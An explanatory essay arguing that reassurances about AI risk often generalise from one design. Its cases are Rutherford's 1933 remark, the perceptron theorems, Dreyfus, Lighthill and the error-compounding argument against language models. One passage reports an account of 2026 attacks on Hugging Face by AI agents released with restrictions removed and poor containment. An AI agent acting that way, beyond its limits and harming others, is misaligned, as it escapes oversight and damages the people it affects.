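# AI risk dismissals that depend on one implementation: how to find, test, record and revisit them

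## How a claim about one design becomes a claim about all AI

Arguments that AI cannot do a particular thing, or cause a particular harm, usually start from a fact about one kind of machine. Researchers have made such arguments about single-layer networks, programs of hand-written rules and today's language models, and they were often right about the machine they studied. The mistake tends to come when someone applies the conclusion to other kinds of machine. Here, a reassurance is a claim that some AI capability or danger is impossible, or too unlikely to need action, and an implementation is the way engineers build a system, at any level from its chips to its surroundings. Similar claims that depend on one implementation are older than AI, and one of the best documented comes from nuclear physics.

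### Rutherford and the proton beam

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester about a quarter-century of work on transmuting atoms. The Times reported the talk the next morning, and *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces a passage from the report. In it, Rutherford accepted that a single reaction might release far more energy than the proton that caused it had brought in, but said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". "In this way" refers to one method, firing protons at nuclei. The next sentence omits that limit: anyone looking for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms was talking moonshine".

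Reports of the remark word it differently, and only some include the limit. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists received the discovery of fission, quotes a version that covers only "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. *Atomic Transmutation* (A. F., 1933), the journal Nature's report of the meeting, includes no limit, and neither does the commonly quoted text, which Today in Science History traces to The Times and the New York Herald Tribune. By 13 September the story had reached New Zealand by cable, and the Otago Daily Times, in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), told its readers that experiments had proved the hope of releasing nature's energy to be moonshine. The newspaper was reporting a remark about proton beams, made two days earlier, as an experimental finding about atoms in general.

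Rutherford was right about proton beams. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his Cambridge laboratory, used a high voltage to accelerate protons into lithium. A proton that strikes a lithium nucleus splits it into two helium nuclei and releases about 17 million electron volts (one electron volt is the energy a proton gains in crossing one volt). Few protons strike a nucleus, because it is tiny and its positive charge repels them. Badash and colleagues give the rate as one in 100 million, and the protons that miss use energy too. Write E for the energy spent on each proton, p for the fraction that hit and Q for the energy released per hit. The beam gains energy only if pQ is greater than E. For protons of one million electron volts, pQ is only 0.17 electron volts, so the beam consumes about six million times the energy it returns. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron,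 told reporters that this was "purely a matter of marksmanship" and that he would keep trying, but the hit rate would have had to rise about six million times for such a beam to break even.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in London. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that he pondered it as he walked the streets, and that he thought of a different arrangement while crossing Southampton Row. If the nuclei of some element split when they absorbed a neutron, and each gave off two neutrons, then in a large enough lump of the element those two would split two more nuclei, and so on. James Chadwick had identified the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. It has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it, and as ANS's *Anniversary*, an essay for the American Nuclear Society, explains, it can travel freely through matter until it meets one.

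This means the experimenter supplies E only once, to start the process, and each later projectile comes from the reaction before it. If, on average, k of the neutrons from each splitting go on to split another nucleus, one starting neutron leads to kⁿ splittings in the nth generation. Below k = 1, the chain dies out. At k = 2, with no losses, the eightieth generation alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Proton beams were still as wasteful as Rutherford had described, but Szilard's scheme did not need them.

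The missing element turned out to be uranium. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produces barium, an element about half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus was splitting and releasing about 200 million electron volts. In March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the extra neutrons. The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech.

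A flaw in an argument for impossibility returns the question to where it was before anyone made the argument, but it is not evidence that the thing is possible. In 1933, it was still uncertain whether a nuclear chain reaction could work. Szilard could not name an element that would sustain one, and none of the physicists he approached showed any enthusiasm. On 21 December 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent on the chain reaction, to withdraw it because he could not make the process work. He heard about fission a few weeks later.

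Rutherford may have seen the gap in his argument himself. Backreaction reports the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. His motive is hard to establish now, but there is clearer evidence of what he knew. In a lecture in January 1936, he described slow neutrons as opening new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity using little energy. A. F. had already pointed to this exception in Nature, a few lines above the moonshine sentence, predicting that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research".

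### The two premises

Reassurances of this kind share a form:

1. No system in class A can do X.
2. Every system that matters is in class A.
3. Therefore no system that matters will do X.

Class A is the covered class, the set of systems for which the proof or evidence holds. Premise 2 is the coverage assumption. The argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. In Rutherford's case, A contains the schemes that need an accelerated charged particle for every reaction, and X is a net gain of energy. Premise 1 was well supported, but premise 2 was false, and most of the newspaper versions omitted it.

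Premise 1 can be mathematically certain and still not support the conclusion. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no construction with compass and unmarked straightedge divides every angle into three equal parts. Someone who concluded that no method can trisect every angle exactly would be wrong, because Archimedes had one two thousand years earlier that needs only two marks on the ruler. The mistake is to apply the theorem to marked rulers, which it does not cover, so rechecking Wantzel's proof would not reveal it.

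Expert agreement has the same weakness. After the Leicester speech, the Associated Press found three American scientists, including the physicist Isidor Rabi, who agreed with Rutherford because of the technical limits he had cited. H. H. Sheldon, chair of the physics department at New York University, disagreed without disputing those limits. He was unwilling to believe that physicists had finished discovering new principles. Both sides could be right, because Rabi's side supported premise 1 and Sheldon doubted premise 2.

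The Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave the best answer in the record that Badash and colleagues assemble. In 1934 someone asked him if the idea of using nuclear energy belonged in science fiction. Landau thought this seemed true of any method that relied on charged particles. But if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, he said, "one is all set". Landau was as discouraging about proton beams as Rutherford, but he limited his doubt to charged particles and identified the discovery that would make nuclear energy possible.

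"Every system that matters" includes systems that nobody has built yet, so the coverage assumption is partly a forecast about what engineers will try. Even a rigorous result about the members of class A cannot provide that forecast. Estimating how likely the assumption is to fail is a separate task that requires its own evidence.

### Capability, danger and physical law

Some reassurances deny that anyone will build a machine with a given capability, while others accept that the machine may exist but deny that it will do great harm. A person can hold one of these views without the other. Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic weights underlay the early estimates of nuclear energy, told the British Association in 1922 that releasing this energy might become the greatest achievement of the human race. In the same address he considered whether the process might run out of control and detonate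 all the water on Earth, but he judged this too remote to take seriously, and so far he has been right.

In the late 1920s Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, declared humanity "powerless to do any titanic physical damage" with subatomic energy. He relied on real data, Aston's curve of binding energies, and concluded from it that only the heavy, radioactive elements release energy when they disintegrate, and that these make up less than one per cent of matter. Badash and colleagues point out that he missed that light nuclei release energy when they fuse, and that one per cent of the minable crust is still a great deal of material. Millikan drew a conclusion about every way of doing such damage from data that covered only one.

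Both kinds of reassurance are common in discussions of AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell collected examples from articles and conferences in his 2019 piece *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. On capability, he cites a report from the AI100 project which said that superhuman robots are probably not possible. The report gave no evidence, and Russell asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. On danger, he cites the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so we need not worry about superhuman AI. This argument is a clear case of the two-premise form. Premise 1 is true of calculators, and the coverage assumption is that superhuman AI will resemble them in every way that matters.

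More serious writers also make this step. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport argued in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligent AI, meaning AI far too capable for people to control. One of his grounds is that scaling up large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, will not be nearly enough. Even if he is right about scaling, his conclusion about the two companies also requires that they will do nothing else, or that whatever else they try will fail. Newport sees this gap. The companies expect their models to help design better successors, and he rejects this as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s without technical detail. He is using that rejection as a coverage assumption, and the age of an idea is weak support for it. Newport also says that AI and language models are different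 things, and that many of the most impressive AI systems have little to do with language models. This seems correct, and it is a good reason not to treat a limit on language models as a limit on AI.

A few arguments need no guess about future designs because their class A contains every physical system. Energy conservation rules out a perpetual motion machine whatever its inventor makes it from. Such arguments still need correct numbers. Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium, whose published mass suggested that a neutron could break up the nucleus without a net input of energy. The physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium, one of the products, was wrong. The correct mass shows that beryllium is stable, so energy conservation would have prevented it from sustaining a chain reaction in any apparatus.

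Arguments from physical law have a different weakness. They often rule out something nobody was proposing. Conservation of energy was never an argument against atomic power, because the energy was already in the nucleus. Rutherford himself had written in 1904 of the enormous store of energy latent in radioactive atoms. Russell's collection includes the argument that no physical quantity, including intelligence, can be infinite, and that fears of superintelligence are therefore overblown. But a machine can be far more capable than people without being infinitely intelligent, so the premise may well hold for every machine anyone could build without supporting the conclusion.

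### What can change in an AI system

Engineers can alter many more parts of an AI system than of a proton beam, and identifying those parts takes some vocabulary. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through rounds of simple arithmetic. Each round, called a layer, multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to each sum (such as replacing negative sums with zero), and passes the results to the next layer. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the stored numbers, which are called weights. Typically, it starts with random weights and then repeats three steps a very large number of times: it runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

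A language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, in which the numbers computed for each token can depend on those computed for the tokens before it. One run through all the model's layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive generation. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. The loop allows more steps because the model can write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and read it back while working towards an answer.

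An agent is a model inside a further loop. A program passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, feeds the results back to the model as new text, and continues until the task is complete or someone stops it. Here, "system" means the model together with its tools, memory, checking steps and computing budget.

An implementation can change at any of these levels:

- Hardware: an operator moves a model from one chip to a thousand and runs many copies of it at once.
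- Architecture: a designer adds a second layer to a network that had one.
- Training method: a developer takes a model that learned by predicting text and trains it further by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.
- Weights: a hospital downloads a model and continues its training on medical notes, which leaves the architecture as it was.
- Tools: a programmer connects a model that is poor at long multiplication to a calculator.
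- Deployment: a company takes a model that answered questions in a chat window and lets it act unattended. Newport describes the attacks on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 in roughly these terms. On his account OpenAI took agents of a common kind, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and let them loose with poor containment.

A reassurance about AI applies only to systems that share the features its evidence depends on. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons, a kind of single-layer network, cannot compute certain functions. Their proofs cover every possible setting of the weights, so better training or faster chips cannot get around them, but adding a second layer might. A test in which a released model refuses dangerous requests is far more fragile evidence, because it covers only one set of weights, one set of tools and one way of using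 them. If a customer retrains that model on a few hundred new examples, the result may no longer apply.

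## Finding which systems an argument covers: perceptrons and symbolic AI

The first step in checking a reassurance is to list every property of the machine that the argument relies on. The systems that have all of those properties form the argument's covered class, and the conclusion may not hold for a system that lacks even one. These properties are easiest to find in a mathematical proof, because a proof has to state its assumptions, so Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons are a good place to start. It is harder to find these properties in criticism written in ordinary prose. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematician James Lighthill both attacked the AI of the 1960s and early 1970s, and both mixed premises about the programs of the time with premises about any machine.

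### The perceptron and its order

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958 as a machine that learns to recognise patterns. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, analysed an abstract version of it. The input is a figure on a grid called the retina, where each square is black or white. In the first stage, a number of simple tests each read some of the squares and output 1 or 0. In the second, the machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. If the tests are φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the weights are α₁, α₂ and so on, and the threshold is θ, the machine answers yes to a figure X exactly when

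α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ

Training adjusts the weights and the threshold, but the tests stay fixed.

Without some limit on the tests, a perceptron could do any task, because one test could compute the answer and the rest of the machine could output it. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many squares a single test has to read. The order of a task is the smallest number k such that some perceptron can do the task with tests that each read at most k squares, using any number of tests and any weights.

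Some tasks that look hard have a low order. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a perceptron can look for violations by checking sets of three squares for a white one midway between two black ones. If it finds none, the figure is convex. Convexity therefore has order at most three on a retina of any size, as Minsky and Papert's *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) had already shown.

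### Why one threshold unit cannot compute XOR

The exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that a single threshold unit computes it, with weight α on the first input, weight β on the second and threshold θ. Each of the four possible inputs imposes a condition:

1. Both inputs are 0, and the answer should be no: 0 ≤ θ.
2. Only the first input is 1, and the answer should be yes: α > θ.
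3. Only the second input is 1, and the answer should be yes: β > θ.
4. Both inputs are 1, and the answer should be no: α + β ≤ θ.

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives α + β > 2θ. Condition 1 means θ is not negative, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore α + β > θ. This contradicts condition 4, so no choice of weights works.

The proof relies on the machine having one threshold unit that adds up weighted inputs, and on those inputs being the original two. With a second layer, the output unit receives something else. Put two hidden units between the inputs and the output:

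- h₁ fires when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, so it detects that at least one input is on.
- h₂ fires when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, so it detects that both are on.
- The output unit fires when h₁ − h₂ > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output unit is still a single threshold unit, so it still could not compute the XOR of its own two inputs. It no longer has to, because the hidden units have turned the four cases into three, which one unit can separate correctly.

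The result often credited to Minsky and Papert, that perceptrons cannot compute XOR, holds only for perceptrons of order one. If the machine has a test that reads both inputs and fires when both are on, the rule x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0 gives the right answer every time, so XOR has order two. Even "perceptrons" is too broad a description of the class this result covers.

### Parity and connectedness

Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs. The machine has to determine whether the number of black squares is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that parity has order n on a retina of n squares, which means that at least one test must read the entire retina.

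Their proof first rewrites every test in terms of simpler ones that check whether all the squares in some set are black, without reading any extra squares. Rearranging the black squares does not change their number, so if a perceptron computes parity, averaging its weights over every rearrangement of the retina gives another perceptron that computes it too. The new perceptron's total depends only on m, the number of black squares, and if no test reads more than k squares, the total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the number of squares on the retina, the right answer switches n times, so the total must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do that at most k times, so k must be at least n.

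Even a perceptron with enough tests of this simple kind would be impractical. For its totals to differ by at least 2 between odd and even figures, some weight must be larger than 2ⁿ, where n is the number of squares. For 20 squares, that is over a million.

A second layer makes the task easy. For n squares, the network has n hidden units. The first fires if at least one square is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. Their output weights alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. If m squares are black, the first m units fire, and the weighted sum is 1 when m is odd and 0 when it is even. For 20 squares, this takes 21 threshold units and no weight larger than 1. The 1967 paper includes the formula behind this network among its worked examples and shows how to build any function of the number of black squares from units like these.

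This network is consistent with the parity theorem because each of its hidden units reads the whole retina, and the theorem rules out only perceptrons whose tests each read part of it. The book calls such a machine a Gamba perceptron, one whose tests are themselves threshold units that may read every square.

The other famous result concerns connectedness, the question of whether a figure is all in one piece. The book's introduction gives a short proof for perceptrons whose tests each read only a small neighbourhood. It uses a long figure in more than one piece. Redrawing either end alone joins the figure up, but redrawing both leaves it in pieces. To classify these figures correctly, the perceptron's total must start below the threshold and rise above it when either end is redrawn. No test is wide enough to read both ends, so redrawing both produces both increases, and the machine wrongly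 answers that the figure is connected. The argument is the same as the one for XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

Minsky and Papert then proved that connectedness has no fixed order. The number of squares that a single test must read keeps growing with the size of the retina, and is many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100 squares.

A less famous theorem in the 1967 paper best shows how much one extra layer can change. Divide the retina into three equal areas, A, B and C. Deciding whether A has more black squares than C is a task of order one, and so is deciding whether B has more than C, but deciding whether both are true has no fixed order. Minsky and Papert took this as a warning that simple relations between simple properties can be prohibitively hard to recognise. That is true for a perceptron of limited order, but three threshold units in two layers can compute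 the combined task on a retina of any size, with one unit for each comparison and a third that fires when both of the others do.

### What the book said about more layers

At least one early reviewer, the mathematician H. D. Block, saw that the theorems covered less than the book's title suggested. He admired the book's "mathematical virtuosity" but objected that Minsky and Papert used the word perceptron for "a restricted subset of the general class". *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), a blog post, quotes his review, including his warning that the book's title would mislead anyone who wanted to learn about perceptrons in general.

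Minsky and Papert discussed machines with several layers in a passage near the end of the book, which the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. They wrote that if a machine has no loops and each layer has a limit on its order, it can compute only tasks of finite order. If the only restriction is the absence of loops, the class is too general to prove much about. For a one-layer perceptron, a theorem guarantees that the training procedure will eventually find suitable weights if they exist. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to expect this guarantee to carry over to machines with several layers, and reported "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". But they called it an important research problem to explain or reject this judgment, and allowed that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem" for multilayer machines.

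O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". The forecast was very wrong, since nearly all of today's leading AI systems are multilayer networks. But Minsky and Papert labelled it an intuition and described the kind of discovery that would overturn it, much as Landau had done for nuclear energy. Readers did more harm by giving the intuition the same authority as the theorems. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of lecture notes, lists what the book established beside what people came to believe. In 1969 nobody knew an efficient way to train multilayer networks, and people took this to mean none existed.

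Papert's *One AI or Many?* (1988) retells the history as the story of Snow White, with neural networks as the princess and Papert and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her, who bring back a pig's heart instead of hers. *Perceptrons* had exposed serious limits of one-layer networks, he wrote, but it was misleading to suggest that these networks were "the heart of connectionism", the project of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. He added that more than half of the book is about things perceptrons can do. He thought AI researchers were almost bound to treat a result about some networks as a verdict on all of them, because they were looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence.

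Papert still thought the theorems should make people cautious about new networks. He contrasted a romantic stance, which presumes a network is free of the perceptron's defects until someone proves otherwise, with a rigorous stance, which presumes it may have them. The rigorous stance is a good rule for someone claiming that a new network works, but using it to argue that the network will fail extends the theorems to machines they don't cover.

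### Backpropagation and the reopened debate

Training a multilayer network requires a way to decide how to change the weights of the hidden units, even though the training examples specify only the correct output. Backpropagation provides one. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. It then works backwards from the error at the output, one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight affects the error, including the weights of the hidden units. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986.

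One early demonstration was a small network that learned XOR. Papert reports that it needed 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle, and he was unsure whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He denied that faster computers explained the revival of neural networks, because the influential demonstrations ran on small machines and could have been done in 1970. He and Minsky also warned that results on toy problems might not hold at a realistic size. That doubt was reasonable in 1988, but networks trained with backpropagation kept improving as developers made them larger.

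Backpropagation can settle on weights that no small change will improve, even when much better ones exist, and it has no general guarantee of finding the better ones. It was therefore not the convergence theorem that the book had mentioned, but it turned out to work well enough. A person who had waited for a guarantee before reconsidering the "sterile" judgment would have missed the change.

The method also did not affect the theorems. In undated comments on an online forum, Minsky wrote that almost all of the book is about whether suitable weights exist, and that a better way of finding weights has no bearing on that. He was right, but he also extended the connectedness result to multilayer networks. He wrote that they could not recognise connectedness either, unless the number of layers was on the order of the number of points in the retina, because a network without loops cannot do the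 necessary recursion. He admitted that he had no decent proof. In an interview, he called the belief that neural networks had escaped the problem a "false rumor".

Minsky's claim about the number of layers is mistaken, as a standard technique from parallel computing shows. The network starts with one unit for every pair of squares, which fires if the two squares are black and adjacent. In each later round, a pair's unit fires if the previous round linked the two squares to each other or linked both to some third square. Each round doubles the length of the paths that the network can detect, so 14 rounds cover paths of 16,384 steps, longer than any path on a 100 by 100 grid needs to be. Each round takes two layers, so with a few more to prepare the input and combine the results, the network needs about 30 layers, compared with roughly 10,000 by Minsky's estimate. It is still enormous, with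 about a trillion units in each round, but its size grows with the cube of the number of squares, not exponentially. How much a network can do with a fixed number of layers is a separate question, which researchers now ask about transformers.

Many researchers abandoned multilayer networks even though the theorems did not cover them. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed participants in 1989 and concluded that mathematics was only part of the reason. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that researchers had considerable room to interpret the proofs differently. In Olazaran's account, the view that the proofs ruled out further progress prevailed because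 symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own authorities and its own system for distributing money. One of his sources was Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, which supported Rosenblatt. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes Denicoff on how much more money ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave to symbolic AI.

Olazaran's method makes it hard to say how much the funding mattered, because it treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of how a controversy ends and not as a possible cause. Readers who think researchers sometimes abandon an approach because it is failing will give technical problems more weight. Minsky and Papert reported that perceptron projects usually did well on very simple problems but got worse rapidly on harder ones, and that larger machines seldom helped much. But Papert's account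 supports Olazaran on rivalry. Papert acknowledged "some hostility" behind the research, and said that part of the motive was a belief that practical applications of neural networks were wasting money and effort.

The lack of progress in the 1970s is weak evidence against multilayer networks, because few people had the money or encouragement to try them. While writing his foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) decided that the more useful question was what Minsky and Papert had understood that later network researchers missed, not whether their book had killed perceptron research.

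### Dreyfus on explicit rules

Symbolic AI programs represented knowledge as symbols and manipulated them using rules that programmers had written. Dreyfus began his case against this approach in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and developed it in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He saw that early programs for chess, translation and pattern recognition did well on simple cases and then stalled. He thought this was because people handle the harder cases differently. A chess master notices a promising part of the board before working through any moves, and a reader takes an ambiguous sentence in the sense that fits the situation, without listing the alternatives.

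Dreyfus argued that a rule-based program faces a regress. Something has to determine when a rule applies, and if that is a further rule, something has to determine when the further rule applies, and so on. People stop the regress through skill and familiarity with their situation, which Dreyfus did not think anyone could write out as a list of facts and rules.

This argument covers programs whose knowledge of a subject consists of explicit rules. It doesn't cover neural networks. A computer running one also follows rules exactly, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about chess or grammar. Nobody has to write down when a sentence means one thing and when it means another, because training adjusts the weights until the network usually picks the right meaning.

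Dreyfus also argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, with needs and practical skills, in a human world. This argument covers many more systems, because it applies to a neural network without a body as much as to a rule-based program. But in 1972 Dreyfus allowed that engineers might in principle build an artificial organism out of components sufficiently like our own, so he did not claim to have ruled out every possible machine.

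He returned to neural networks in 1988, in an essay with his brother Stuart published in the same issue of the journal Daedalus as Papert's. The brothers thought that neural networks had lost out to symbolic AI early on without a fair trial. They also thought that networks might avoid the objection to explicit rules, because a network can learn a skill from examples without anyone supplying a theory of the subject. But any set of examples fits many generalisations, and the brothers suspected that a network would learn the ones people find sensible only if it shared much of the brain's structure, and probably human needs and a human body as well.

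Dreyfus had therefore exempted neural networks from his argument about rules but not from his argument about bodies. The argument about rules has lasted better. Language models have no bodies, yet they resolve ambiguous sentences and pick out relevant facts across a huge range of subjects. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the models learned from text written by people who do have bodies. That may explain how the models acquired these abilities, but the defender would still be conceding that a machine can acquire them without a body of its own.

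### Lighthill on combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) presents his survey with responses from specialists. He called the survey a "highly personal view", based on two months of reading and discussion. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer-based study of the nervous system, and a category between them that he called building robots, where he found progress most disappointing. According to an overview published with the survey, it caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

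Lighthill's best-known technical objection was combinatorial explosion. When a program solves problems by trying sequences of steps, the number of possible sequences multiplies with each added step, so a method that works on a small puzzle can become hopeless on a realistic problem. According to *Lighthill report*, an encyclopedia article on his survey, he concluded that general methods quickly became impractical and that programs needed detailed heuristics (rules of thumb) for each particular problem.

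In chess, the number of possible move sequences grows quickly as a program looks further ahead. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead eight moves, four by each side, produces 35⁸ possible sequences, or about 2.25 trillion. A computer that examined a million final positions a second would need about 26 days to choose one move.

Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work without changing the value of the move that the program chooses. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees at least an even position, and then finds that one of the opponent's replies to another move would win a piece. It can reject the second move without examining the other 34 replies, because the first move is better. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 final positions, or about three million, which would take three seconds. This is roughly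 twice the square root of the original number of positions.

This is the ideal case, in which the program always examines the best move first. A program that could do that would hardly need to search, and examining moves in the worst order saves nothing. Even with perfect ordering, the number of positions still grows exponentially. Looking 16 moves ahead would require examining about 4.5 trillion positions, twice as many as looking eight moves ahead without pruning. Chess programmers were already using alpha-beta in the 1960s, so Lighthill's objection applied to programs that had it.

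John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it. He agreed that chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur, and mentioned his £250 bet that they would do better by 1978. He lost the bet to David Levy, an international master who beat the best program of the day in 1978.

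### Which premises apply to any machine

Separating the premises of these arguments gives a different covered class for almost every one:

| Premise | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Dreyfus: skilled people do not work by following explicit rules | People, and no machine directly |
| Dreyfus: rules need further rules to determine when they apply | Programs whose knowledge consists of explicit rules |
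| Dreyfus: intelligence needs a human-like body and needs | Any machine without them |
| Lighthill: the number of sequences multiplies with each step | The problem itself, whatever machine tackles it |
| Lighthill: people must supply the knowledge that narrows the search | Programs that cannot learn this knowledge |
| McCarthy: playing chess seems to require looking ahead | Any chess player, human or machine |

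No machine design can change the number of chess positions, but that number limits a machine only if the machine has to examine a large share of them. Lighthill had good reason to think that the general-purpose programs of his day had to. They could avoid it only if people supplied knowledge of the particular problem by hand.

Machine learning changed this. A chess program has to stop searching long before the end of most games, so it needs an evaluation function, which estimates how good each final position is. Programmers used to write these functions themselves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its own by playing against itself, starting from the rules. Its neural network estimated the likely result from any position and suggested which moves to examine, so it could ignore nearly all of the tree of possible games, which was as large as it had been in 1973. AlphaZero beat Stockfish,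 then one of the strongest programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

McCarthy's premise that the steps needed to solve a problem depend mostly on the problem is harder to judge. He thought a brain and a computer would both have to look ahead to play chess. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer that reached grandmaster strength in fast online games without a search procedure. But they trained it on evaluations from Stockfish, which does search, and a network may look ahead to some extent inside its layers. So chess may still require looking ahead, but only some implementations need a separate search program to do it.

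McCarthy, an optimist about AI, also made a coverage error. He expected master-level chess to require programs that could recognise general patterns of play, not just improvements to existing methods of tree search. In 1983 the chess machine Belle reached master level by searching very fast on purpose-built hardware. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second, with an evaluation function that its engineers had largely designed by hand. Faster hardware had taken tree search further than either McCarthy or the critic expected.

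The critics were largely right about the designs of their own day. The rule-based expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s were expensive to maintain and failed easily outside their narrow subjects, as Dreyfus would have expected. McCarthy conceded that some researchers had been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics, and that inventors of supposedly universal problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed. Lighthill was also right that progress in machine translation and speech recognition had been disappointing.

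His forecast was much less accurate. He expected that within 25 years researchers would abandon the work he had classed as building robots, and that the rest of the field would split between engineering and the study of the brain. He classed neural network models as part of the study of the brain. The methods that eventually worked for speech and translation grew out of research he had not counted as automation.

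## Separating the limits of a language model from the limits of a system built with it

A limit on a language model is a limit on the whole system only if nothing else in the system makes up for it. But critics of language models often reason from what a model does in one forward pass, or in one attempt at a task, because they can describe that exactly.

### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025, made the best-known argument of this kind. Suppose each token that a language model writes has a probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

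(1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If e is 1%, half of all answers have gone wrong by the 69th token, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about once in 23,000 attempts. In talks in 2023 LeCun concluded that models that write this way are doomed, though his slide allowed that a major redesign might fix the problem.

The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

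Treating the error rate e as constant is a rough approximation at best. Many tokens are almost forced, such as the end of a long word or a closing bracket, and only a few involve a real decision, so n should arguably count the decisions. The error rate also differs between models. Half of all answers fail at a length of about 0.69/e, so a developer who cuts the error rate to a tenth can get answers ten times as long with the same reliability.

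Whether errors are independent matters because, at the same average error rate, clustered errors cause fewer tasks to fail. A model that makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half has an average error rate of 1%. The formula predicts that it will succeed on 37% of 100-step tasks, but it succeeds on 57%.

The assumption that the model never recovers does most of the work. Suppose instead that a model on track goes off track with probability 1% at each step, and that a model off track gets back with probability 20%. If x is the share of time it spends on track in the long run, departures and returns have to balance:

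0.01x = 0.2(1 − x)

This gives x = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. The model settles at that level within about 20 steps and stays there however long the task is.

The 95% is the chance that the model is on track at a given moment, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is still one in 23,000. Which number matters depends on whether errors in the task can be corrected. A programmer can break something, repair it an hour later and still end up with a working program, but nobody can take back an email that an agent has sent to the wrong person.

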